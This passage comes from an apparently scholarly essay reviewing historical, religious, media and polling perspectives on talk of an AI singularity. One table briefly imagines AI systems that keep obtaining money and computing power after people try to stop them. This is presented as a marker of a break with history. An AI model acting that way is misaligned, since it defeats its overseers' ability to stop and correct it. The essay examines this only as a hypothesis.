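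One of Donoho's examples supports the claim about stories. In 2020 companies produced Covid vaccines in about a year, though people had been told to expect a decade, and hardly anyone called this a singularity. AI may have received the label because the singularity story already existed. But that story was also about thinking machines, and ChatGPT, unlike a vaccine, seemed to be one, so people may have used the label because it fit. Researchers could test the two explanations by comparing countries where Kurzweil's books were widely read with similar countries where they were not, but Donoho offers no such comparison.

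Donoho's explanation of the progress has held up only partly so far. He predicted that making models bigger would pay off much less over the next decade, because nobody could afford to multiply the cost of training by another hundred or thousand. He also expected open research to narrow the gap with secretive companies. The decade has seven years left, but progress on Epoch's capabilities index has sped up since he wrote, and the companies with the best models keep most of their methods to themselves. If sharing were the main source of speed, progress at the frontier should have slowed. Donoho could point out that the faster pace came with reasoning models, which changed the method as well as the size, and that companies train these models on tasks with automatically checked answers, much like his competitions. That would support his claim about competitions but not his claim about sharing,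 since a company can run such competitions in private.

### Would one break make another more likely?

Fisher and Severini argue that disagreements about AI's future are mostly about history. They divide the debate into transformationalists, who expect AI to remake society, and skeptics, who don't. To hold either view, a person has to decide whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how long a stretch of history is relevant to a prediction, and whether new ideas will outpace new obstacles. The last question leads to three possible worlds. In "stagnation", obstacles grow faster than innovations; in a "steady state", the two keep pace; and in a "singularity", innovations grow faster.

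They find hidden assumptions on both sides. Modis, Kurzweil's critic, assumes that S-curves describe almost everything. Bostrom rejects Kurzweil's method and relies on surveys of experts instead, but about two-thirds of the respondents to one important survey came from conferences that its creators ran. These respondents may simply have repeated Kurzweil's ideas to Bostrom as expert opinion.

Fisher and Severini are right that technical knowledge alone won't settle the dispute, but they go too far when they write that the proposed answers can't be proved scientifically. Economists are trying to measure whether the returns to research are above 1, which is close to the question of whether innovations outpace obstacles, though they have no clear answer so far. New evidence also changes some minds, at least within a camp. The AI 2027 group, which already belonged to the transformationalist camp,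 moved its dates by years in November 2026 after reading METR's assessment of Anthropic, but it didn't revise its view of history. Its change of dates therefore doesn't show that data can move people between camps.

Shalizi and Farrell use the industrial revolution to turn attention away from a future singularity, but if a break of this size has happened before, nobody can dismiss another one as unprecedented. The estimate of how likely it is depends on whether one counts by years or by doublings of the economy. Hanson's series of growth stages has two breaks in about two million years, the start of farming and the start of industry. Counting by years gives a chance of about one in ten thousand for any given century. The economy has doubled roughly 25 times in all, so counting by doublings gives a chance of about 8 per cent for each one. At 3 per cent growth the economy doubles about four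 times in a century, which puts the chance of a break in the next hundred years at about 30 per cent.

Two events are far too few to show which count is right. The first is more plausible if breaks come from rare accidents, and the second if they come about as people and ideas accumulate. Anyone who relies on the industrial revolution as a precedent should at least take the higher figure seriously.

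Farrell's best answer is that another break would probably resemble the last one, which was slow, uneven and full of political conflict. However, farming took several thousand years to spread around the world, and industry took about two centuries. If the pattern holds, the next transformation will be faster than the last and may not stay slow for long.

### What would count against the historical reading

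Shalizi's version made a claim about 1918 that can be checked. Farrell's loses that advantage because, if the slow singularity has no end, he can call anything AI does the latest part of it, even an intelligence explosion. To make a definite claim, he would have to name effects unlike those of any earlier industrial change, and the table includes some candidates.

| Effect of AI | Closest industrial precedent | What would go beyond it |
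|---|---|---|
| Workers lose out | In Britain, output per worker rose much faster than wages from about 1780 to 1840 | Wages fall for decades in most occupations, and no new kinds of work replace the old |
| Rapid growth | China's economy doubled about every seven years from 1980 to 2010 while it caught up with richer countries | The richest economies double in under four years, with nobody ahead of them to copy |
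| Machines improve machines | Machine tools cut the parts for better machine tools | AI designs its successors without human researchers, and each arrives sooner |
| Loss of control | Markets crash and bureaucracies do harm that no official intended | AI systems keep obtaining money and computing power after people have tried to stop them |

The precedents matter because some effects that sound new have happened before. A Lancashire weaver in 1830 would have recognised twenty years of stagnant wages and soaring profits, though many people would call it a new era if AI caused it.

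None of the four had gone beyond its precedent by late 2026. Machine improvement has come closest. Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of the work of designing its successor, which no machine tool ever did, but people still supervise that work. Loss of control would most damage Farrell's comparison. Markets and ministries consist of people and stop if those people stop taking part. An AI system that kept operating without anyone's cooperation would be a different kind of thing, even if it shared many features with a bureaucracy.

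Future evidence could also support Farrell. Printing eventually led to editors and libel laws, and banking to deposit insurance, usually after long campaigns and much damage. Suppose that by 2045 courts, unions and regulators have brought AI under similar rules, output in rich countries has never grown by more than 5 per cent a year outside a recovery, and human researchers still decide what the next models will be. The slow singularity would then have described the period better than any of the forecasts of a break by then.

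## Field studies and texts: religion and anxiety in talk of the singularity

Chiang sees capitalism behind the fear of superintelligence. Some scholars of religion instead see the Jewish and Christian story of the end of the world, with technology in God's place. They base this on close reading of books and time spent with believers. Other researchers have counted words in newspapers, a method that covers far more people but makes it harder to tell what they mean.

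### Geraci's comparison with ancient apocalypses

In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) compared popular science books about robots with early Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2010) names two books each by Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec as his main sources. The ancient texts include 2 Baruch, 4 Ezra, 1 Enoch, the letters of Paul and the Book of Revelation.

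Moravec and Kurzweil expect computers to improve exponentially until they far exceed human intelligence. They expect people then to copy, or "upload", their minds into machines and live for ever in a virtual world, where simulations will bring back the dead. Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, list four features that this story shares with the ancient ones. The table adds a fifth, the certainty of the outcome, from Geraci's other work.

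| Feature | Ancient apocalypses | Moravec and Kurzweil | Closeness of the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| A divided world | Good struggles against evil | The mind is valuable and the body holds it back | Loose, since a body is a limitation and not an enemy |
| Alienation | Good people suffer while the wicked rule | People learn slowly, forget and die | Loose |
| A new world | God establishes a kingdom without evil | Intelligent machines and uploaded minds spread across the universe | Close |
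| New bodies | People receive glorified, angelic bodies | People move into machines | Close on immortality, loose on bodies |
| Certainty | God has fixed the outcome | Evolution and exponential progress make it inevitable | Close |

4 Ezra and 2 Baruch, written after Rome destroyed Jerusalem, ask why God let the wicked win. Kurzweil complains that brains are slow and mortal. A definition of "alienation" broad enough to cover both also covers anyone who has forgotten a name or feared death. Moravec expects minds eventually to do without bodies, whereas Christians traditionally hope for a resurrected body. Neither he nor Kurzweil describes anything like the Last Judgement, which is central to Revelation.

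The resemblance to religion also varies by author. Geraci notes that the engineer Kevin Warwick expects people to add computers to their brains rather than leave their bodies. Good's intelligence explosion involves no uploading, resurrection or paradise. We can therefore learn a good deal about Kurzweil's school from the comparison with religion, but little about someone who only expects AI to take over AI research.

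Geraci thinks that apocalyptic beliefs pervade Western culture and that the books result from them, rather than merely resembling them. But people everywhere fear death, so similar hopes could arise without those beliefs. To show that religion matters, he contrasts the West with Japan, where Shinto priests performed rituals when factories introduced their first robots, and where the roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature. This is good evidence that religion can affect how people receive machines, but weaker evidence that apocalyptic hopes for AI need a Christian background. Japan has apocalyptic movements of its own, and Masayoshi Son, the founder of the Japanese company SoftBank, is one of the world's best-known believers in the singularity.

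Geraci also tried to find out how far the ideas had spread among people who build robots. At Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, where Moravec had worked, many people told him they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims. In his survey of robotics enthusiasts, 30 per cent had read at least one of the books. The respondents had volunteered through websites such as robots.net, so they were probably keener than most, and people can read a book without believing it. Geraci also cites the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*'s 2008 special report on the singularity, although most of its contributors thought a singularity was far off or impossible. The report shows that engineers considered the idea worth discussing, but it is evidence against the view that they shared the faith.

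### Singularitarianism as a movement

Some believers have organised. In 1991 a member of the Extropians, a group that hoped to overcome human limits through technology, coined the word "singularitarian" for someone who believes in a singularity. It later meant someone who works to bring one about. In 2000 Yudkowsky set out *The Singularitarian Principles*, which describes the singularity as a secular, non-mystical event, and co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Kurzweil defines a singularitarian more personally, as someone who understands the singularity and has thought about what it means for their own life.

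The movement's critics were quick to call it a religion. In 2008 the science journalist John Horgan described the singularity as "a religious rather than a scientific vision". Geraci also classes transhumanism, the wider movement for overcoming human limits through technology, as religious. He relies on the historian David Chidester's definition of religion as the negotiation of what it means to be human in relation to the superhuman and the subhuman. This definition fits singularitarians well, but it is broad enough to include a university seminar on animal rights and machine consciousness. If religion requires worship, most singularitarians are not religious in this sense. The dispute is partly about what "religion" means, and settling it would not show when machines will improve themselves.

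### Singler's anthropology of anxiety

The anthropologist Beth Singler studied living believers. Geraci and Robinson summarise her as arguing that both hopeful and fearful visions of AI stem from anxiety. She uses "anxiety" broadly, to include the ability to imagine future pain as well as remember past pain. In what she calls an anthropology of anxiety, a researcher records when people express fear, describes the forms it takes, and looks for the cultural influences behind them.

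Singler's hopeful case is a two-day transhumanist conference at a British university in March 2016. About 60 people attended, mostly young white men studying philosophy or science. Singler joined in the discussions, including a group for newcomers, although she already knew the ideas. One speaker argued that people have a duty to end suffering and should use technology to raise everyone's normal level of happiness. Others looked forward to descendants who would leave Earth and might no longer be recognisably human. When Singler suggested that the group's search for the foundation of all goodness sounded like talk about God, its members strongly denied it.

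She concludes that their hope rests on anxiety about the world as it is. This is true in a sense, but it is true of almost any reformer. A doctor who hopes to cure malaria is also unhappy with the present, and we learn little about the doctor's forecast by calling this anxiety.

Her example of fear comes from LessWrong, the online forum that Yudkowsky founded, where she read discussions without taking part. In 2010 a member called Roko proposed that a future superintelligence might punish everyone who had known it was possible but had not helped to build it, torturing simulated copies of those who had died. Hearing the argument would put a person at risk, so people named it Roko's basilisk, after the mythical creature that kills with a look. Yudkowsky banned the topic and wrote that the post had caused "actual psychological damage" to at least some readers.

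The basilisk adds the judgement that is missing from Moravec and Kurzweil. Some members of the forum themselves compared it to the God they had heard about in Sunday school. Others thought of Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the possible punishment for disbelief is infinite.

To explain the fear, Singler adapts an idea from the anthropologist Mary Douglas, who described dirt as "matter out of place". She suggests that people fear AI because they perceive a "mind out of place", a mind where they don't expect one. She finds similar unease in Twitter replies to a 2018 video of a humanoid robot leaping over obstacles. Many of the replies mention the *Terminator* films. But a leaping robot is also strong, and people may simply imagine it chasing them. Researchers could separate the two explanations by showing people equally strong machines that differ only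 in how much they seem to think.

The choice of cases is a larger problem. Roko's basilisk is probably the strangest thing that ever happened on LessWrong, which is why outsiders have heard of it. Singler takes her figures on members' age and religion from a 2016 community survey that also included a question about the basilisk. About four-fifths of those who answered said they had never felt anxious about it. More than half of the rest said they had, but only because they worried about everything. Some readers may have suffered, but the episode can't represent the whole community. Alarmed replies to a robot video can't represent its whole audience either, unless someone also counts the bored and amused replies.

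Fieldwork is nevertheless the best way to learn what an idea means to the people who hold it and what they do with it. Singler shows that both groups turned their visions into calls to action, and that members of a determinedly secular forum recognised a religious pattern in their own fears. She warns that anyone who asks only whether such visions come true will miss what they reveal about discontent with the present. She is right, but studying that discontent does not tell us whether the visions will come true.

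In her later work, including *Will AI Create A Religion?* (Singler, 2024), Singler looks more broadly at how people discuss AI in religious terms. For one earlier study, she collected tweets by people who felt "blessed by the algorithm", often because a website had shown their posts to a large audience. Nobody expects such an algorithm to set off an intelligence explosion. People evidently use religious language about powerful systems whose workings they can't see, so the language alone is weak evidence that they believe in a singularity.

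### Thelot's case that the fears are ancient

Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council, goes further than Singler by treating the resemblance as a reason to give the warnings less weight in policy. Thelot finds six stages in stories about the end of the world: a corrupt present, a prophecy, a time of trials, a threat to human survival, a rescue and a perfect new age. In the AI version, people have flawed bodies, and prophets promise that technology will free them. Job losses and upheaval follow, then a superintelligence that does not share human values threatens everyone. The researcher who can give it the right values is the saviour, and the story ends in abundance and digital immortality.

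Few people tell this whole story. Talk of flawed bodies and immortality comes mostly from Kurzweil's side, and talk of a threat to survival from people like Yudkowsky, who do not think a happy ending is assured. Thelot also describes the catastrophe as a necessary step towards paradise, but those who warn of it want to prevent it. The story fits company leaders such as Altman better, since they speak of both danger and abundance.

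The six stages also fit warnings that were correct. In 1974 two chemists warned that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators would destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Scientists reported a hole over Antarctica in 1985, governments agreed to phase out the gases two years later, and the layer is slowly recovering. This story has a polluted world, a prophecy, a trial, a threat to life, a rescue by experts and a restored sky. Dismissing the chemists' warning because it resembled Revelation would have been a serious mistake.

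The record of past apocalyptic predictions is a better argument for suspicion. Thelot points to a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predicted apocalypses, and Geraci, in *Engineering Prophecies*, writes that no apocalyptic vision has yet come true. However, if a prediction of human extinction had come true, nobody would be left to read the list, so the record of those predictions would look the same whatever the real danger. The record is more informative about predictions of a paradise on Earth, which would have left witnesses.

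Geraci also admits that Moravec and Kurzweil, unlike most prophets, have followers who can measure technical progress. He objects that exponential growth eventually runs out of resources and that their extrapolations can't account for surprises. These objections are better than the religious parallel and don't depend on it. Geraci added in 2018 that Moravec's vision seemed little closer than in the 1980s. This still looks right about uploading minds, but much less so about intelligent machines.

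### When believers change their minds

People who expect a singularity often reply that, unlike prophets, they give reasons and dates, and revise them. Kurzweil, for instance, answers the charge that his view is religious by pointing to decades of data on computing.

But prophets do all of this too. The American preacher William Miller calculated from the Book of Daniel that Christ would return by March 1844. When that date passed, his followers settled on 22 October. When that day passed too, many left the movement, while others decided the date had been right but the event had taken place in heaven. The Panacea Society, an English religious community that believed its garden in Bedford was the original Eden, was more cautious. According to Geraci and Robinson, its last member died in 2012, having spent most of her life waiting for Christ's return.

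When and why people revise a forecast can show whether it rests on an inherited story or on evidence. If it rests on a story, its dates should move mainly after they fail. If it rests on evidence, they should move beforehand, in both directions, in response to measurements that the forecasters don't control. In 2025 the *AI 2027* forecasters moved their dates later, and in November 2026 they moved them much closer, mainly because of METR's assessment of Anthropic. Both changes came before the end of 2027. Unlike the Millerites, these forecasters behaved as people do when they respond to evidence.

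The case is not conclusive, because people looking for signs of the end would also bring their dates forward after alarming news. The group's earlier move to a later date is better evidence, since it made the story less dramatic, but a later date also protects a forecast from failing soon. The group could provide a stronger test by writing down in advance which results would move its dates, in which direction and by how much, and then keeping to those rules.

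Yudkowsky changed his mind in a different way. He helped to found the Singularity Institute to speed up the singularity, but within eight months he began to worry that a highly intelligent machine would not automatically be benevolent. He then turned to the problem of making AI safe. Thelot's six stages fit him both before and after this change, so they can't explain it. It can be explained by the argument that a machine may be very good at pursuing goals that are bad for people. Yet he still believed that superintelligence was coming, and revised only his view of what it would do. His case shows that arguments can reverse a believer's hopes, but not whether they could also have weakened the underlying expectation.

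### Hopes and fears in newspapers

Studies of a few believers can't show what moves the wider public, so researchers have turned to large collections of text. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) searched more than 3 million New York Times articles from 1986 to 2016 and found over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. Three paid online workers read each paragraph, rated its optimism and marked specific hopes and fears. A singularity could count as a hope if it brought benefits such as immortality, or as a fear if machines replaced or killed people.

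Articles about AI became much more common from late 2009, and optimistic ones outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one throughout. The share of AI articles that expressed fear of losing control more than tripled from its level in the 1980s. This rise is based on only 231 mentions of loss of control in thirty years. The researchers also accepted a label if just one of three workers had chosen it. When they checked this rule on military uses of AI, about a fifth of the labels were wrong.

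Fast and Horvitz could not say what caused the increase in coverage. It followed advances in neural networks, but also a front-page story about a meeting, which Horvitz had helped to organise, where scientists discussed whether people might lose control of AI, so an advance and a scare had again come close together. Films are a less likely explanation for the growing fear, because the link between AI and science fiction in the newspaper's keywords was strongest in the early 1990s. But keywords are a crude guide, because a journalist can borrow an image from *Terminator* without writing about science fiction.

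Later studies cover the period in which AI became part of daily life. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) cites several that found a sharp increase in news coverage. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) found that articles about AI risk made up a small share of the Wall Street Journal before 2016 and that the topic has been prominent since. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compared countries and found that the share of articles about each type of risk differed between them, except for privacy and security.

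These differences are hard to explain if a constant, ancient fear drives the warnings. One reply is that old fears need new events to trigger them. Geraci's later work, as presented in ThePrint's *Science borrowed salvation from Christianity. Then came new religious movement—Apocalyptic AI*, is compatible with this. He traces the promise of salvation to Christian theology but also describes anxieties that came from America's conflict with the Soviet Union. On this account, the story takes an old form, but the strength of the fear depends on recent events.

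*Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) examines how people use such stories. It draws on 371,312 newspaper articles, about 1.4 million tweets, and 57 interviews with 44 people who worked in AI. Thirty interviews took place in 2021, before ChatGPT, and the rest in 2023. The researchers looked for frames, or shared ways of interpreting a subject, and found three main debates: whether people design AI's abilities or the abilities emerge from scale, whether AI is a tool or something like a mind, and whether to slow its development down or speed it up. Interviewees used frames to keep up with the news, talk to people outside their field, decide who was responsible for AI's effects, and weigh conflicting goals.

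This supports a modest version of the lens reading, in which ideas about AI help people organise a confusing present. But Anthis and colleagues aimed to build a theory rather than test one, and they found their interviewees through online AI events, so they can't tell how common each use is among the public.

### How to find out what drives the talk

None of these studies tests whether mentions of the singularity follow new AI systems, job losses or films. A suitable test would use weekly data from a fixed set of newspapers and social media accounts, from 2010 to the present. Researchers would first have to remove articles about black holes and companies called Singularity. They would also count articles that only repeat an executive's declaration separately, since one remark by Musk can produce dozens.

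They could then fit a model such as

log(expected mentions) = baseline + log(all articles) + a × AI advances + b × layoffs + c × films

where each event also has effects in the following weeks. If a were 0.2, an advance of standard size would raise mentions by about 22 per cent. To keep hindsight out, the researchers would have to fix the size of each event without looking at the coverage, for example by using benchmark gains for AI systems, the number of jobs lost for layoffs, and ticket sales for films. The unease claim predicts that b will be larger than a when they compare events of typical size. If a is larger, the talk mainly follows the technology. A large c would suggest that the talk owes much to fiction. Films are the easiest cause to isolate, because studios set release dates months ahead and can't know which AI systems will appear that week.

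Layoffs are harder to use as a test, because companies increasingly blame them on AI, which makes them news about the technology too. Comparing local newspapers could avoid this problem, since a new AI system reaches every town at once, but a factory closure caused by a trade dispute affects only some. If the unease claim is right, talk of the singularity should rise more in the affected towns than in similar towns elsewhere.

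The test would need many such closures. Suppose the newspapers in the affected towns together mention the singularity 20 times in an ordinary week, and the number typically varies by 10 from week to week. With 25 separate closures, the average would be uncertain by about 2 mentions, so the researchers could only just detect a rise of 4 mentions, or a fifth. If they found no rise, unease about jobs might still have a small effect, but it could hardly be the main reason people talk about the singularity.

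## Surveys and experiments: who expects a singularity, and what the idea does to them

Pollsters can ask people what they believe, which counts of newspaper articles can't show, but they almost never use the word "singularity". They ask whether machines will outthink people, how soon, and whether the outcome will be bad, and the answers are less consistent than one might expect.

### How soon people expect superhuman AI

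The researchers in AI Impacts' latest survey gave machines an even chance of doing every task better than people by 2042. Ordinary Americans expect advanced AI much sooner. The AIMS survey (Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience) covered 3,500 people in nationally representative samples in 2021 and 2023 (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024). *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that in 2023 the median expected wait was two years for AGI and five years for both human-level AI and superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the subject, reports a similar result in *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, with 49 per cent of respondents expecting superhuman AI within five years.

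These answers are hard to take as considered forecasts. AGI and human-level AI usually mean much the same thing, yet the median estimates for their arrival differ by three years. *Public opinion on AI safety* reports that the median estimate for sentient AI was also five years. Many respondents may have meant "soon", whatever kind of advanced AI the question mentioned.

A Gallup question from 2025 comes closer to the idea of a break. BetaNews' *Half of Americans think AI is a threat, the other half don't* (2025) reports that 49 per cent of American adults called AI "just the latest in a long line of technological advancements", while another 49 per cent called it "very different" from earlier technologies and a threat to people and society. The second option combines two claims, so Kurzweil, who thinks AI is very different and wonderful, would have no answer to choose. This makes 49 per cent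 a poor estimate of how many people expect a break.

YouGov asked separately about several possible outcomes when it polled 1,770 American adults for Yahoo in October 2025. Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things* (2025) reports that 61 per cent thought it somewhat or very likely that AI "will never surpass human intelligence". But 63 per cent thought it likely that AI will become too intellectually advanced for people to control, and 53 per cent that it will destroy humanity. Since 61 and 63 add up to 124, at least 24 per cent must have thought both of the first two outcomes likely. By the same arithmetic, at least 14 per cent must have thought it likely both that AI will never surpass human intelligence and that it will destroy humanity.

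Some respondents may have had a consistent view, because a machine can be dangerous without being smarter than people, and "somewhat likely" may mean only a real possibility. But people also tend to agree with statements that pollsters put to them, which makes separate worries look more closely connected than they are.

### Extinction, jobs and company

The share of Americans who fear extinction depends heavily on the question. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that a third of respondents to an October 2026 poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos said the growth of AI brought a high risk of extinction. In late September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that nearly three-quarters were concerned about human survival. The table adds the Yahoo poll and two others, from YouGov's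 *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* and Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), which covers a survey for Politico.

| Source | What respondents agreed to | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The Pulse of NH | A "high risk" of human extinction | 33 per cent |
| YouGov | Very or somewhat concerned that a technology will end the human race | 41 per cent |
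| Android Central | Somewhat or very likely that AI will destroy humanity | 53 per cent |
| Blaze Media | Destruction almost certain, or a significant or moderate risk | 63 per cent |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73 per cent |

The polls at the top and bottom of the table were only weeks apart, so a change of mood can't explain much of the 40-point gap. A better explanation is that the 73 per cent mostly measures worry, while the 33 per cent is closer to a measure of belief. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5 per cent can sincerely be concerned about it without calling the risk high.

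When Politico's pollster asked the same question in six countries, between 55 and 65 per cent of people in each saw at least a moderate risk, according to IRTAFAX's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), so the fear is not confined to America. Both young and old share it, but which group worries more varies by country. In a Russian survey of 1,800 adults in November 2026, 68 per cent of people over 60 thought fears of losing control of AI were justified, compared with 49 per cent of those under 30, according to Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026). In the United States, AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* finds more concern among the young than the old.

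More people see a high risk in ordinary harms than in extinction. In the ABC poll, 65 per cent saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs, and 62 per cent that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that adults under 30 largely expect AI to make connection with others harder to find. On large-scale harm, Quinnipiac found that 52 per cent were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent about AI agents acting on their own, the danger that is prominent in talk of the singularity.

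Since 2021 Pew has asked how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 38 per cent in 2022 to 52 per cent in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. It has stayed between 50 and 52 per cent since then, although the models have improved greatly. Within individual age groups, however, the share has changed a lot. The table compares these changes with the share who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years.

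| Age | More concerned than excited, 2024 to 2026 | Expect fewer jobs, 2024 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 39 to 55 per cent | 61 to 73 per cent |
| 30–49 | 47 to 51 per cent | 66 to 74 per cent |
| 50–64 | 56 to 47 per cent | 69 to 72 per cent |
| 65 and over | 59 to 59 per cent | 58 to 63 per cent |

Concern about AI rose more in groups where pessimism about jobs rose more, and it fell in the group where that pessimism rose least. We would expect this if unease about work drives attitudes to AI. But there are only four groups, and each figure could easily be off by several points. And the question is about AI in daily life, which people can dislike without expecting a superintelligence.

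YouGov (2025) found that concern about AI ending the human race had risen since March of that year, while fewer people expected AI to cut jobs in their own industry. If fears of extinction were mainly disguised fears about work, they should have fallen too. A defender of the unease claim could answer that people may worry about jobs in general while feeling safe in their own industry.

### Who believes it, and which way the influence runs

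Polls of the whole population can't show whether the same people hold both fears. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a survey of 2,051 adults in mid-September, comes closer to showing this. People who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about it in other ways, while age and party made little difference.

Three studies measured the strength of such links. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025) asked Swedes when they expected superintelligent machines beyond human control. *Suspicious of AI?* examined belief in conspiracies involving AI, an extreme form of distrust. *Corporate sustainability and artificial intelligence-enabled workforce transformation* measured employees' anxiety about AI and their job insecurity. The figures below are correlations, except the last, which is a standardised coefficient, a closely related measure. Both are zero when two things are unrelated.

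| Belief or feeling | Related to | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Longer expected wait for uncontrollable superintelligence | Age | −0.19 |
| The same | Self-rated knowledge of AI | 0.14 |
| The same | Education | Under 0.09 either way |
| Belief in AI conspiracies | Seeing AI as a threat to society | 0.63 |
| The same | Seeing AI as autonomous | 0.32 |
| The same | Seeing AI as intelligent | 0.09, possibly chance |
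| Anxiety about AI | Job insecurity | 0.59 |

Among the Swedes, older people expected superintelligence sooner, and people who thought they knew more about AI expected it later. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation it explains, so age accounts for less than 4 per cent of the variation in expected dates, and self-rated knowledge for about 2 per cent. The second result counts somewhat against the view that only ignorance makes superintelligence seem remote, but the effect is tiny, and we can infer little from it about specialists.

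Worries are much more strongly linked to one another. In the conspiracy study, how intelligent people thought AI was barely correlated with how much they thought it threatened society (0.05). Participants were rating AI as they saw it then, so they might have expected a future superintelligence to be more frightening. Still, thinking AI is intelligent is evidently different from fearing it. YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump?* (2026) found that heavy users were more likely to say AI is already better than people at various kinds of question. But in Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), daily users were almost as worried as Americans overall, at 48 per cent compared with half.

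Religion may affect how people respond to such fears. The psychologist Matthew Billet and his colleagues studied belief in the end of the world from any cause. *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) reports that the details of these beliefs predict whether people want to prevent dangers such as AI or ignore them. Billet told DW that people who think they have a part to play in the apocalypse, and expect a utopia after it, can tolerate threats that distress others. These findings don't show whether religious people expect a singularity sooner.

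None of these correlations can distinguish the lens reading from its rivals. The study of employees, for example, treats anxiety about AI as the cause of job insecurity, and its coefficient accounts for about a third of the differences in insecurity. But the coefficient would be much the same if job insecurity caused the anxiety, as it might for a clerk who hears that her department will close.

Surveys that find anxiety among people who believe superintelligence is near raise the same problem. The anxiety may have come first, as the unease claim holds, and made stories about runaway machines convincing because they gave people something specific to worry about. Or people may have read the technical arguments, concluded that superintelligence is near, and then begun to worry. Reading a lot of news about AI could also cause both the belief and the anxiety. *Artificial intelligence anxiety*,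 a psychiatric review, notes that media stories and warnings from prominent experts may strengthen catastrophic fears of this kind.

Finding no correlation would not refute the unease claim either. If Billet is right that apocalyptic beliefs help people cope, anxiety could lead someone to the belief, and the belief could then calm them. A survey taken afterwards would find them calm, much like the executives who sounded cheerful about the singularity in 2026.

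Interviewing the same people repeatedly would help show whether their fears or their forecasts change first. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) questioned 1,320 adults in June and July, of whom 1,241 had also answered in February or March. With a panel like this, researchers could check whether people who feared for their jobs in winter expected superhuman AI sooner than they had before when asked again in summer, and whether early believers had become more afraid for their jobs. Other changes in people's lives between the interviews could still explain the results. An experiment avoids this problem because researchers randomly assign what each person reads.

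### Do stories of extinction distract people?

Critics such as O'Sullivan claim that talk of a distant catastrophe distracts people from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether this happens to individual readers. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants, recruited through the survey platform Prolific and balanced for ideology and gender. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

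The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with their opening sentences, on AI as a threat to human existence, its present harms, or its benefits. The control group read none. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines to read like the New York Times.

Participants then judged existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first experiment, they rated how likely AI was to cause a harm "or be capable of causing" it. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this wording might confuse how probable a harm is with how serious it would be, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. They used all three questions in the third.

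The table shows the effect of the existential headlines. The adjusted p-value allows for the large number of hypotheses (69) that the researchers registered in advance. A value below 0.05 is usually taken to mean that chance is unlikely to explain the result.

| Judgement | Experiment and scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm | First, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Under 0.01 |
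| The same | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI can cause immediate harm | First, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Under 0.01 |
| The same | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| The same | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| The same | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The headlines made existential harm seem more plausible, but did not consistently make present harms seem less serious. In all groups of the third experiment, people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones. In the first experiment, fear of existential harm, if anything, increased fear of present harms. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* treats the result as an example of a general rule that people who worry about one harm from AI tend to worry about others too. This fits the strong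 correlations between worries in surveys.

The only sign of distraction is the drop of 0.42 in the second experiment, which deserves more attention than the paper's title suggests. The third experiment did not reproduce it. The unadjusted p-value there implies that the true effect was probably between −0.2 and +0.4, so a drop as large as 0.42 is unlikely. But chance would not easily produce such a large difference between the two results. They might differ because half of the second sample was British, or because its members rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind, while the third sample rated them all.

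A rating scale can also miss distraction, because a person with limited attention can still rate both dangers nine out of ten. A better test would make people divide a fixed budget between the two dangers, or record which articles they choose to read a week later. Reading five headlines also can't reproduce the effect of years of coverage.

The experiments therefore weaken the version of the lens reading in which stories about superintelligence distract people from present troubles. They don't test the claim that present unease makes such stories attractive, because Hoes and Gilardi varied the stories, not the unease. They also don't show what happens in institutions, where money and time for hearings are limited. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts their result with the argument of Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential policy agendas can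 hide documented harms.

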